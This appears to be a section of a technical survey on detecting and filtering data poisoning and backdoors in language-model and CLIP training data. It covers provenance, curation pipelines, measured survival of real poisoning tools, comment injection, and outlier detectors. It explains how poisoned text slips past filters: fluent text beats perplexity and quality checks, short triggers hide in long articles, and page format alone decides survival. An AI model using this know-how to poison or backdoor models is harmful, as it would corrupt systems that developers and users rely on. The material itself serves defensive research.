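An allowlist admits only sources the developer has chosen in advance. It requires almost no extra computation and keeps out every unknown site, including newly registered ones. But it also keeps out nearly everything else on the web, which is a major drawback for pretraining, and Carlini and colleagues call any notion of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best".

A domain's popularity is not enough to show that its content is safe. The phishing researchers used a list of a million popular domains to set aside legitimate sites, but they also had to set aside web-hosting services because criminals had put phishing pages on them. A developer who allowed every popular domain would let in anything that users publish on those services. Almost any allowlist would also include Wikipedia, and would therefore let in a malicious edit in its latest snapshot.

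Carlini and colleagues mention a different rule, trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would need to control many sites. But most original writing appears in only one place, so applying the rule to text would discard much of what a developer wants and favour whatever people copy most.

User comments need separate treatment because the owner of a good website may not have written everything on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, the program that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of planted comments. They estimate that an attempt to plant a comment on a random Common Crawl page would have a 0.13% chance of getting it into a finished corpus after ordinary filtering. An attacker could make many attempts because commenting is easy to automate.

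During extraction, the developer can store comments separately from the article, label them as text by unknown authors, and either drop them or test them more strictly. Dropping them loses some useful corrections, such as a reader pointing out that an article gives the wrong month for planting garlic, but the loss is modest because Graf and colleagues detected comment sections on only about one page in thirty. Their scan looked for the signatures of known comment platforms, so a filter built the same way would miss comment systems that websites built themselves. On a forum, users write the whole page, so dropping their text means dropping the forum.

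### Signed records and bills of materials

Digital signatures protect published hashes against an intruder who can edit the website. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane (2021) observed that training data rarely came with more than an MD5 hash. MD5 is outdated, and attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. They proposed that a dataset's creator use a private key to sign a manifest, a file that describes the dataset and lists its hashes. The developer verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes, and trains only if everything matches. For a large dataset, the manifest can list a hash for each chunk, so that several machines can check the data at once. A manifest can also refer to other manifests, which lets the developer trace a finished model back to the data and software used to make it.

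Stokes and colleagues' system detects tampering between the creator and the developer, but not anything that a contractor did before the creator signed the manifest. Their claim that it prevents data poisoning is therefore too strong. The design also assumes that the signing service, its computers and the organisations that issue certificates are secure.

Maintainers who can distribute their files directly have a simpler option, content-addressed distribution, in which a hash of the files identifies the download. *ScatSpotter* (2024), an image dataset for detecting dog waste, uses this method. Developers don't need to trust whoever hosts the copy, but they still need to get the identifier from a reliable source, such as the original paper.

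A data bill of materials lists what went into a dataset. OWASP recommends tools such as CycloneDX for recording where data came from and how it was transformed. A supplier can leave things out, so the list doesn't prove what the dataset contains, but it saves a lot of time when something goes wrong. For example, Carlini and colleagues note that LAION-Aesthetics consists almost entirely of images from the larger LAION-2B-en. If the maintainers of the larger dataset warned of poison in it, a developer who had used only the smaller one might not realise, without such a list, that the warning applied to them.

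Detailed records also produce false alarms. *kgsteward* (2026), a tool for maintaining linked databases, computes a hash over a dataset's sources and the scripts that process them. Adding a comment line to a script changes the hash, so the tool rebuilds the dataset and everything derived from it. This wastes computing time, but ignoring script changes would be worse, because a changed script can alter every document it touches. The tool also recomputes the hash after processing, since some scripts modify the files it hashed at the start.

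Provenance records are most useful for purchased data. The buyer can require the seller by contract to name its suppliers, sign every delivery and keep an identifier for each contributor. If 300 strange answers turn up in a set written by 50 people, the buyer can find out who wrote them and remove everything else those people submitted. The seller can lie, but it risks losing the contract and its reputation.

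For a web crawl, the developer has to write the provenance record, which usually contains little more than an address, a time and a hash. Even when these are accurate, the author can remain unknown. Nobody can vet the owners of 5.6 million domains, and few of them sign what they publish. Image lists can reveal even less about the source. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* explains that the extraction process keeps the address of the image file but not the address of the page where the image appeared. The two can be on different websites, in which case the developer doesn't know which site supplied the caption.

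### Testing data one source at a time

Good records of origin also make it possible to group training data by source and test each group as a whole, as Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues did in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017). They described this as the first use of provenance to filter out poison before training. The models in question at the time were small classifiers.

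The method trains one model on all the data and another on all the data except one source's. If the second model performs better on a trusted test set, the method discards that source. Testing whole groups makes harm easier to detect, because a single bad example barely affects a model but a hundred from the same sensor might noticeably worsen it. It also requires far fewer training runs than testing every example separately.

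When no trusted test set exists, the method splits each source's data between training and evaluation, then has to remove the suspected source from both halves. In an example with 200 good points and 30 poisoned ones, removing the poison from the training half alone lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the poisoned points in the evaluation half now counted as mistakes. The test would therefore have kept the bad source. Removing the poison from both halves raised accuracy to 93%.

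The method assumes that nobody can forge the records of origin, that sources act independently, and that the attacker controls only some of them. The experiments simulated small networks of devices. The defence raised accuracy from 68% to 80% when each device supplied ten points and a tenth of the devices were compromised; a model trained with all the poison removed reached 87%. It lowered accuracy from 86% to 83% when each device supplied 50 points and the same share were compromised, presumably because it discarded data from good devices. When each device supplied 100 points, the defence stopped helping once the attacker controlled half the devices.

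Running this on a web crawl would mean training a model for every domain, or 5.6 million models for LAION-400M. It is also risky to assume that domains are independent, since one person can register hundreds of them. The method suits a fine-tuning set from 40 contractors much better, because 40 short training runs are practical and the developer knows who the contractors are. Even there, it would probably miss a contractor who planted a backdoor, because it checks for a drop in overall accuracy, and Baracaldo and colleagues considered only attacks that cause one.

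## Text filters and quality classifiers

When nobody can establish who wrote a page, developers have to judge it by its text. They already run web text through a curation pipeline, a fixed sequence of programs that turns a raw crawl into a training corpus. These pipelines may remove some poison, but only by accident, because developers didn't build them to detect it.

Filtering pipelines discard most of their input. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open language model of the same name, lists how many web documents remained after each stage of building the Dolma 3 dataset.

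| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters, including a language filter | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

About one document in 80 reaches the final mix. Because a pipeline discards most documents of nearly every kind, discarding most poisoned ones is little evidence that it screens for poison. It works as a poison check only if it keeps a smaller share of poisoned documents than of harmless ones.

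### Extracting text and identifying its language

The source of a web page mixes the article with menus, cookie notices and formatting instructions, and an extraction program tries to keep only the article. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, built an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens called FineWeb. They used an extractor called Trafilatura because Common Crawl's ready-made text files kept too many menus, and a small model trained on Trafilatura's output did better on benchmarks. Dolma 3 uses a different extractor, Resiliparse. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes another pipeline, cites a finding that Resiliparse produces training text about as good as Trafilatura's and runs eight times faster. None of these comparisons measured how much poisoned text the extractors let through.

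An extractor removes poison in parts of the page it can't read. Graf and colleagues checked whether someone could poison a corpus by buying advertisements. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements, because they load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. They then opened 10,000 pages in a browser. Most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames that an extractor can't read, and none of the readable text came from an advertiser.

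Extraction also removes the pages of some crawler tarpits, which waste unwanted crawlers' time with an endless maze of generated pages. For their 2026 study *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues ran a tarpit called Iocaine, whose pages contain titles, metadata and links but no article. The extractor Trafilatura found no main text in 1,999 of 2,000 such pages. Two other extractors kept the link text, which left the pages for later filters to handle.

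A language filter then estimates how likely each page is to be in English, and FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), about 60% of Common Crawl documents fail this test. Removing them also removes any poison in other languages. But FineWeb2 is a multilingual corpus built from the documents that FineWeb's English filter rejected, so a poisoned Czech page removed from FineWeb could still end up in FineWeb2.

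Language filters identify languages accurately but don't test whether the text makes sense. *CORTEX* cites recall of 1.000 for English and 0.984 for Chinese on a standard benchmark. A second tarpit, Nepenthes, uses a Markov generator, which chooses each word according to how often it followed the preceding words in a sample text. The output is fluent for a few words at a time but nonsense overall, and 99.6% of it passed as English.

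### Rules about length, symbols and repetition

Developers next apply simple rules, called heuristics. Dolma 3's pipeline drops pages from blocklisted spam and adult websites, pages that are too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols, too much repetition or common spam phrases. The filters for C4, an older web corpus, discarded any page containing a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code.

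Rule-based filters stop crude poison, such as a page that repeats a slogan 200 times or a page of random characters, which probably has too many symbols. They also remove good text, because they judge it by proxies such as line length and keywords. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) gives the example of a rule that sometimes discards valuable material by deleting every line containing the word "javascript".

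Developers choose the rules by their effect on benchmark scores, so the rules don't target poison. Penedo and colleagues compared a better and a worse batch of web text on more than 50 statistics and picked 16 candidate rules. They trained small models on the text each rule left and kept the three rules that raised benchmark scores the most. Together, the three removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. Backdoored models score normally on benchmarks, so a rule that removed every backdoor from the data and nothing else would not have been selected.

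Most rules accept or reject a whole page. *FLUX* (2026) criticises this because it discards good passages on messy pages, and the FLUX pipeline removes individual lines where it can. Whole-page rules also keep a poisoned page's false sentence if they accept the long, well-written article around it. Removing lines would only help if the planted line broke a rule by itself.

### Perplexity

Some pipelines also filter documents by perplexity, the measure of unpredictability that Souly and colleagues used in their experiments. A language model reads the document and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a document of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

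perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

Predictable text has low perplexity. If a language model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four tokens of a text, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

CC-100, an older corpus, kept only text with low perplexity under a simple language model trained on Wikipedia. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports using a separate perplexity threshold for each language. Most of the well-known English pipelines don't filter by perplexity.

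A perplexity filter would probably catch gibberish like the documents Souly and colleagues planted. It also caught Markov text in tests by Zhang and colleagues, where only about 1% of Nepenthes pages passed after an extractor had removed the HTML tags. With the tags left in, 23% passed when the generator was trained on web text and 68% when it was trained on books, because the tags are very predictable and lower the average perplexity. Developers should therefore run the filter after extraction.

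Fluent poison passes perplexity filters. Text from the Poison Fountain campaign had a median perplexity of 31, while FineWeb's was 42. Any cutoff strict enough to remove half of the poison would remove more than half of FineWeb. The poison was still more predictable than FineWeb when the researchers repeated the comparison with two larger language models.

The filter can also miss a trigger because it averages over the whole document. Suppose an article of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 40, and an attacker replaces five of the tokens with a trigger so odd that the model gives each of its tokens a probability of 1 in 50,000. The article's perplexity rises only to about 41.5, well within the range of ordinary writing. A test has to score individual words to detect the trigger.

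### Near-duplicates and MinHash

Exact copies are easy to find because their hashes match. In Dolma 3, removing them cut the documents that had passed the rules by 67%. Near-copies, such as the same article with two different footers, have different hashes. To find them, a pipeline splits each document into overlapping runs of words and compares the sets of runs. The Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items in the two sets combined:

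J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sentences "prune roses in late winter before new buds open" and "prune roses in late winter before new leaves open" each contain seven runs of three words. They share five of the nine distinct runs, so their similarity is 5/9, or about 56%. In a long document, changing one word would barely lower the similarity.

Comparing every pair among 12.8 billion documents would take about 80 billion billion comparisons. MinHash avoids this by applying a hash function to every run of words in a document, which turns each run into a number, and keeping only the smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Penedo and colleagues use runs of five words and 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight. They treat two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. Two documents with similarity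 s meet this condition with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is about 5% at a similarity of 50%, 77% at 75%, and almost 100% at 90%.

Some developers double-check the matches. Dolma 3's developers computed the actual Jaccard similarity for each pair within a group of suspected duplicates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a final comparison by edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Beam's developers still accept some false positives to run the process quickly on new data.

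Deduplication would defeat an attacker who posted the same page on 250 websites, because only one copy would remain. It also reduced 179 archived captures of a blogger's tarpit, which reused a small pool of pages, to 55 documents. It does little against text that a program generates afresh each time. Of 2,000 responses that Zhang and colleagues collected from Poison Fountain, 98% were unique. Deduplication also did not affect whether the comments that Graf and colleagues planted survived, presumably because the articles above them were all different.

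Deduplication can raise the share of strange text. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated 96 crawls against each other, they lost as much as 90% of the oldest ones. In one old crawl they examined, the remaining text contained more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists than the removed text. This is probably because people copy good writing, so deduplication removes a lot of it and leaves junk that appears only once. The researchers switched to deduplicating each crawl separately. But a page that stays online for years can then enter the corpus once per crawl, so a single poisoned page could appear dozens of times.

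### Learned quality classifiers

The last stage is usually a classifier that gives each document a quality score. Dolma 3's classifier uses fastText, which runs quickly because it relies mostly on which words and short phrases occur. Dolma 3's developers trained the classifier to distinguish examples of good text from ordinary web pages. The good examples came from collections of chatbot conversations and a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

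To build FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus of educational pages, Penedo and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate its ratings. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025) notes that a threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion. On pages set aside for testing, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82%. The researchers counted Llama 3's ratings as the correct answers, so this score measures how well the classifier reproduced those ratings.

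A quality classifier removes poison that reads like junk, such as keyword spam. In the pipeline for the DCLM-baseline corpus, the classifier was the stage that stopped Nepenthes. But none of these classifiers checks whether a page's claims are true, so a well-written false explanation can score higher than a real page that sells products. Zhang and colleagues found that DCLM-baseline's classifier scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also scored the poison slightly higher than FineWeb text, at 1.21 against 1.14.

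Pages that a quality classifier misjudges can do extra damage when developers use its scores to decide how often to repeat a document. *Olmo 3* gives an example in which developers discard the lowest-scoring 40% of documents and repeat the top 5% seven times. A poisoned document with a high enough score would appear in training seven times. Nobody seems to have measured whether seven copies of one poisoned document do as much harm as seven different ones.

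### How real poison fared

Zhang and colleagues tested whole pipelines on the output of three tools in real use: Poison Fountain, Nepenthes and Iocaine. Website owners who use Poison Fountain forward AI crawlers' requests to a service that returns freshly generated text or code with deliberate errors. The researchers collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 and classified 968 as text and 1,003 as code, leaving out a few that were mixed or unreadable. They also generated 2,000 pages with Iocaine and 4,000 with Nepenthes, half of these from old books and half from web text.

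Three people checked a sample of 322 Poison Fountain documents because language models given the same instructions agreed poorly with human readers. They found at least one error in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents. One text document was a news story about the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that doesn't exist. One code document contained only valid commands, but the program did the opposite of what it should.

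The researchers reproduced four public pipelines: FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline for text, and StarCoder2 for code. For comparison, they also ran real material through the pipelines, including unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, unfiltered code files from GitHub, and samples of two finished corpora, FineWeb for text and The Stack for code. Because most of Poison Fountain's text is written like technical documentation, they added real documentation from seven open-source software projects.

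StarCoder2's pipeline kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, 95.0% of the raw GitHub code and 95.3% of The Stack. As a poison check, it would have a recall of 6.4% and a false positive rate of 5.0% on the raw GitHub code. Filtering also barely changed the share of defective code in the poison, which was 65.2% among the audited code documents that survived. Simple automatic checks would not have done much better. Nearly all of the poisoned code was syntactically valid, and it tried to load missing libraries 3.0% of the time, compared with 10.0% for real code from The Stack. StarCoder2 draws on code repositories rather than web crawls, so these results apply only if someone uploads the poisoned code to a repository.

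Survival rates for text varied enormously between pipelines.

| | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes (from books) | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes (from web text) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Sample of FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

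DCLM-baseline's pipeline removed 99.9% of the Poison Fountain text, but it also removed 99.8% of the raw crawl and 98.8% of the FineWeb sample, so its high recall is little evidence that it can distinguish poisoned text from other web text.

C4's pipeline kept poison more than three times as often as it kept raw web pages, partly because only 28.1% of the raw crawl was in English. But even among pages that passed the language filter, it kept only 46.8%, slightly less than its rate for poison. This raises the poison's share of the corpus, so if one document in a million were Poison Fountain text before the pipeline, about 3.3 in a million would be afterwards.

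FineWeb's pipeline kept 33.2% of English pages and 13.0% of Poison Fountain's text, which includes news stories as well as documentation, but there is no sign that it detected the errors in the poison. A single rule about the characters in a page's words accounted for 97.2% of the poison removed, and the same rule removed nearly all of the real documentation. Of the poison written as documentation, 1.6% survived, compared with 0.3% of real documentation. The exact ratio means little because the 0.3% is only about six documents out of 2,000. Among the audited text documents, 27 survived the pipeline, and 23 of those were defective.

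Page format alone could determine whether nonsense text passed the filters. The researchers copied the page layout of the blogger's tarpit, filled it with text from their own Markov generator, and changed one feature of the format at a time. The text was equally meaningless in every version, but the survival rate under FineWeb's pipeline ranged from 0.0% to 91.9%.

The researchers did not train a model on Poison Fountain's output to see whether it does any harm. They therefore tested poison from three published attacks that are known to change how models behave. One plants a rare word in film reviews, another corrupts a model that completes code, and the third teaches a chatbot to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. They ran each poisoned document and its clean original through the same filters. The survival rates of poisoned and clean documents never differed by more than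 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned versions survived more often. The rare word lowered survival by 3.4 points, entirely because of a perplexity filter that the public pipelines don't include.

Some of the tools' output has already reached the data that developers use. Zhang and colleagues searched six monthly Common Crawl releases from the first half of 2026 for pages from web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. They found 564 distinct documents, of which 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. All of them were from sites run by the tools' developers, so the search gives little indication of how many other websites use such tools. They also found that two 2025 crawls contained 36 Nepenthes pages, and that one of these pages was in the released FineWeb corpus. FineWeb's language filter had scored that page as English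 with a confidence of 0.985, although it contained a nonsensical sentence about the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas.

### Comments under ordinary articles

The pipeline filters poison in a comment section differently, because it evaluates the comment together with the article above it. Graf and colleagues estimated a 0.13% chance of success per attempt by multiplying the probabilities that the page has a comment section, that the extractor keeps the comment, and that the page then passes the filters.

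0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The last factor combines three filters from Dolma 3. Of the pages with planted comments, 28.8% passed the rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier. Overall, 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived all three filters, not far below the 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so nearly all of the protection came from discarding pages that the pipeline would have discarded anyway.

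Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but the comparison applies to an attacker who tries every page in the archive. The first factor also overstates the attacker's reach, because it counts every page with a detected comment section. In a larger scan of 372,883 such pages, only 23% accepted comments without an account, and some websites have defences against automated posting that the researchers couldn't see.

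The estimate also comes from a single pipeline. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain text passed the filters, depending on the pipeline, so the figure for comments could be very different for a developer who doesn't use Dolma 3's filters.

Experiments by Graf and colleagues suggest that comments that survive filtering can affect a model. The researchers planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

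Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the score of the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, from 52.5% to 71.5%. Poisoning only 0.001% raised it to 63.7%. At 0.001%, the smallest model's score changed by only 3 points, so the larger models were more sensitive to small amounts of poison. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the largest model scored 54.0% at the 0.1% poisoning rate, compared with 51.3% for a model never trained on poisoned data.

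Some of the planted comments were formatted as conversations with user and assistant labels, which a filter could easily find. Filtering them out would offer little protection to a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, because unlabelled comments shifted the largest model's preferences by 18.2 points before fine-tuning, almost as much as the labelled ones. After fine-tuning, the unlabelled comments had no measurable effect on that model.

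### Rewriting the corpus with a language model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This also changes any poison the pages contain. Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed all of Dolma 3's filters, planted four kinds of poison in them (257 to 310 documents for each kind), and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

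Rewriting almost eliminated poison that depends on exact strings. Gibberish following a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents, and text that taught a model to repeat a user's instructions survived in 1.0%. For poison meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents, but the harmful answer survived in 70.0%. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%.

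A paraphrasing model is meant to preserve meaning, so a false claim stays false even if the writing improves. Without the trigger, the harmful answers no longer teach a model to hide the behaviour, and ordinary safety tests would be more likely to detect it, but the developer would still be training on harmful text. The researchers counted what survived in the documents but didn't train models on the rewritten versions, so the effect on a finished model is unknown.

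Rewriting also requires running a language model over every paragraph. FineWeb-Edu's small classifier took 6,000 hours on high-end graphics processors to score 15 trillion tokens, and rewriting that much text would take far more. A developer might reasonably rewrite only comments and other text from unknown authors.

### Form and content

Text filters and quality classifiers measure what language a text is in, how long, repetitive or predictable it is, and how closely it resembles writing that people have judged to be good. They filter out badly written or badly formatted poisoned text just as they do other bad pages. They don't check whether statements are true or run code to see whether it works.

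Checking content automatically is difficult. Zhang and colleagues looked for strings that would identify Poison Fountain's output elsewhere on the web, but each error they had confirmed appeared only once in 2,000 documents. They also tried flagging names in code that were missing from a large reference list. This wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine names, because no list contains every name programmers have invented. They recommend verifying facts, program behaviour and the libraries that code refers to, and watching online communities for disclosures. Watching communities is much easier, because all three sources whose output they found in Common Crawl had been named on Reddit, and a developer can add the addresses of such sources to a blocklist in minutes.

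Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need near-perfect recall to stop pretraining backdoors like theirs, in which a few documents state as fact what the model should do when the trigger appears. They consider monitoring the finished model's behavior more practical. No filter tested here comes close to near-perfect recall without also discarding almost all the clean documents.

Neither survival study tested a proprietary pipeline. Large AI companies may run extra checks that would catch more of this poison. Outsiders can't tell whether they do because, as Penedo and colleagues note, companies often treat their curation methods as trade secrets.

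## Outlier tests on words and representations

Outlier tests compare a word or a document with the material around it and flag whatever is unusual. They all assume that poison is a small minority that differs from clean data in some way the test can measure. This assumption fails if poison makes up half of a batch, because it is then no longer unusual, or if it differs only in ways the test doesn't measure. The tests can also flag clean examples that are unusual, such as a recipe written in Middle English, which is an outlier in almost any corpus.

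### Deleting one word at a time

A perplexity filter can miss a strange trigger because it averages over a whole document. ONION, a method that Qi and colleagues published in 2021, measures the effect of each word separately. A language model first computes the perplexity of a sentence, p₀. The program then deletes word i, computes the perplexity of what remains, pᵢ, puts the word back and moves on to the next one. The suspicion score of word i is

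sᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

A high score means that the sentence becomes much more predictable without the word. The program removes every word that scores above a threshold.

Suppose a sentence of ten tokens has a perplexity of 30, and someone inserts an eleventh token that the model gives a probability of 1 in 50,000. If the probabilities of the other tokens stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 59. Deleting the inserted token lowers the perplexity back to 30, for a score of 29. Deleting a typical original token instead raises it to about 63, for a score of −4.

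ONION takes a lot of computation to run on a large corpus. The language model has to process a 20-word sentence about 20 more times to score every word, so a scan takes roughly 20 times as much computation as an ordinary perplexity filter. ONION was designed mainly to clean user inputs to a finished model, which arrive one short piece at a time.

Surnames, chemical names and typing errors can all score as high as a trigger, and web text is full of them. ONION also can't detect a fluent false claim about a brand of printer, because no single word in it needs to be surprising.

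### Searching for a group within a class

Other tests use representations. Researchers developed the best-known ones for classifiers, models that sort images or texts into fixed classes. In a typical attack, the attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and labels them all with a chosen class. That class then contains both genuine examples and examples with the trigger. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), by Tran, Li and Madry, explains why a model trained on this data tends to separate the two. The trigger alone is a strong clue to the label, so training pushes the model to amplify it.

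Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the simplest test based on this idea. The developer trains a classifier on the suspect data, runs every example through it, and records the representation in the final layer. A clustering program then splits each class into two groups, and the developer treats the smaller group as poisoned. But the program splits a class even when all of its examples are clean. In a clean class of dog photographs, it might separate indoor pictures from outdoor ones, and the developer would discard the smaller group.

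Tran, Li and Madry's method, spectral signatures, searches for a direction instead of a group. For the examples in one class, with representations h₁ to hₙ, the developer computes the mean h̄ and subtracts it from each representation, which is called centring. The next step is to find the top singular vector v of the centred representations. This is the direction, written as a vector of length 1, along which they are most spread out. The score of example i is its squared projection on that direction:

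sᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

The developer removes the highest-scoring examples and uses an estimate of the poisoned share to decide how many.

This example uses representations of two numbers, though real ones contain hundreds or more. Six film reviews are labelled "positive". Two contain a trigger, three are ordinary, and one is a clean review written in rhyme. The mean of the six representations is (4, 4). After subtracting the mean, the squares sum to 22 for each coordinate, and the products of the two coordinates sum to 14. The top direction is therefore v = (1, 1)/√2, along which the squared projections sum to 36, compared with 8 in the perpendicular direction.

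| Review | Representation | After centring | Projection on v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (5, 3) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | (3, 5) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | (3, 3) | (−1, −1) | −1.41 | 2 |
| Clean, in rhyme | (1, 1) | (−3, −3) | −4.24 | 18 |
| Poisoned | (7, 5) | (3, 1) | 2.83 | 8 |
| Poisoned | (5, 7) | (1, 3) | 2.83 | 8 |

The rhyming review scores more than twice as high as either poisoned one. Removing the three highest-scoring reviews eliminates both poisoned ones and the rhyming one, for a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 25%. A developer who expects only one poisoned review and removes only the highest-scoring one would discard the rhyming review and keep both poisoned ones.

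*SCRUB-FL* (2026) changes the formula by leaving out the squaring and flagging projections far above the mean. This would avoid flagging the rhyming review here only if the program happened to return v rather than −v. Both vectors describe the same line, so a program may return either. With −v, the signs flip and the rhyming review has by far the highest score. Measuring each representation's distance from the origin can't replace finding the direction, because Tran, Li and Madry found that these distances overlapped substantially for clean and poisoned examples.

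SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, can detect poison that spectral signatures miss because clean data varies more in another direction. Suppose clean reviews have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction, perhaps because they vary in length, and 1 in another. If a trigger shifts a few reviews by 5 in the second direction, spectral signatures would pick the first and miss them. SPECTRE first rescales the representations so that clean data varies equally in every direction (whitening), which makes the shift of 5 stand out. Poison can distort the mean and spread used for rescaling, so SPECTRE estimates both with statistics that a small minority of examples can't move far. It then ranks the examples along the unusual directions and removes the top ones.

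The results of these three methods vary greatly between attacks. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested them on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. They planted backdoors in eight ways, cleaned the data with each method, retrained the model, and measured how often it correctly classified pictures containing the trigger. A model without a backdoor should classify about 86% of these pictures correctly.

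In one experiment, 1.5% of the pictures were altered and given false labels. Without a defense, the model classified 20% of the triggered pictures correctly. Activation clustering and SPECTRE left this figure at 20%, while spectral signatures raised it to 31%. In another experiment, 5% of the pictures were altered but kept their correct labels. The model scored 42% without a defense, 51% after either activation clustering or SPECTRE, and 86% after spectral signatures.

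*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast. Activation clustering cut the success rate of one backdoor from 91% to 4%, but that of another only from 90% to 89%. A developer doesn't know which attack, if any, a dataset contains, so they can't tell which result to expect.

### Scanning captioned pictures from the web

Web pictures come with captions but no class labels. Developers use them to train models like CLIP, which learns to give a picture and its caption similar representations. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for poison in such data with general-purpose outlier tests that need no labels.

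One of these was the isolation forest, which dates from 2008. It repeatedly cuts the data in two at a random value of a random coordinate until every point is alone, and outliers need fewer cuts. Both coordinates of the six film reviews range from 1 to 7, and the first cut has a 1/3 chance of falling between 1 and 3, which would isolate the rhyming review. Each poisoned review has a 1/6 chance of being alone after one cut, and the ordinary reviews have no chance. The method builds many random trees this way (Huang and colleagues used 100) and averages the number of cuts. It would also rank the clean rhyming review as the most suspicious of the six.

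The other tests measure how crowded an example's neighbourhood is. The k-distance of an example is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, and the researchers set k to 16. An example can have a large k-distance simply because its whole region is sparse, so a second test, the simplified local outlier factor, compares it with the k-distances of its neighbours:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) × Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o), summed over the k nearest neighbours o of q

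If a picture's 16th neighbour is 0.6 away and each of its neighbours has a k-distance of 0.3, the picture scores 2. A third test, DAO, adjusts these ratios for how distances grow in different parts of the data.

Poisoned pictures that share a trigger resemble each other, so they could form a dense cluster. The researchers avoided this by comparing each picture only with a random batch of about 2,000. If one example in 10,000 is poisoned, a batch rarely contains more than one or two poisoned pictures, so their nearest neighbours are clean pictures some distance away.

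The researchers trained CLIP models on 2.3 million captioned pictures from Conceptual Captions 3M, the dataset in which Carlini and colleagues had searched for malicious replacements. They poisoned the data in ten ways, at rates of 0.01% to 0.1%, and measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one. Across the attacks, SLOF's AUC ranged from 97% to nearly 100% with an older type of image network and from 71% to 99% with a newer type. Since the developer controls the scan, the researchers suggest scanning with the older network and then training any model on the cleaned data.

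A detector with an excellent AUC can still rank many clean pictures as more suspicious than the poisoned ones. For one attack that poisoned 0.01% of the dataset, the AUC was 99.86%, so on average 0.14% of the clean pictures, or about 3,200, ranked above each poisoned one. The dataset contained about 230 poisoned pictures.

Huang and colleagues therefore removed a generous 10% of the data and retrained the model. In seven of nine attacks, the success rate fell below 1%, and in the other two it fell to 10% and 15%. The model's performance on clean pictures barely changed. They report that removing 5% was enough to stop most attacks. But at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, removing 10% means discarding about 1,000 pictures for each poisoned one.

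The scan took 15 minutes on four high-end graphics processors, compared with 4.1 and 11.2 hours for two older detectors on the same hardware. These times exclude training the CLIP model that supplies the representations. That training took about 100 processor-hours, about a hundred times as many as the scan.

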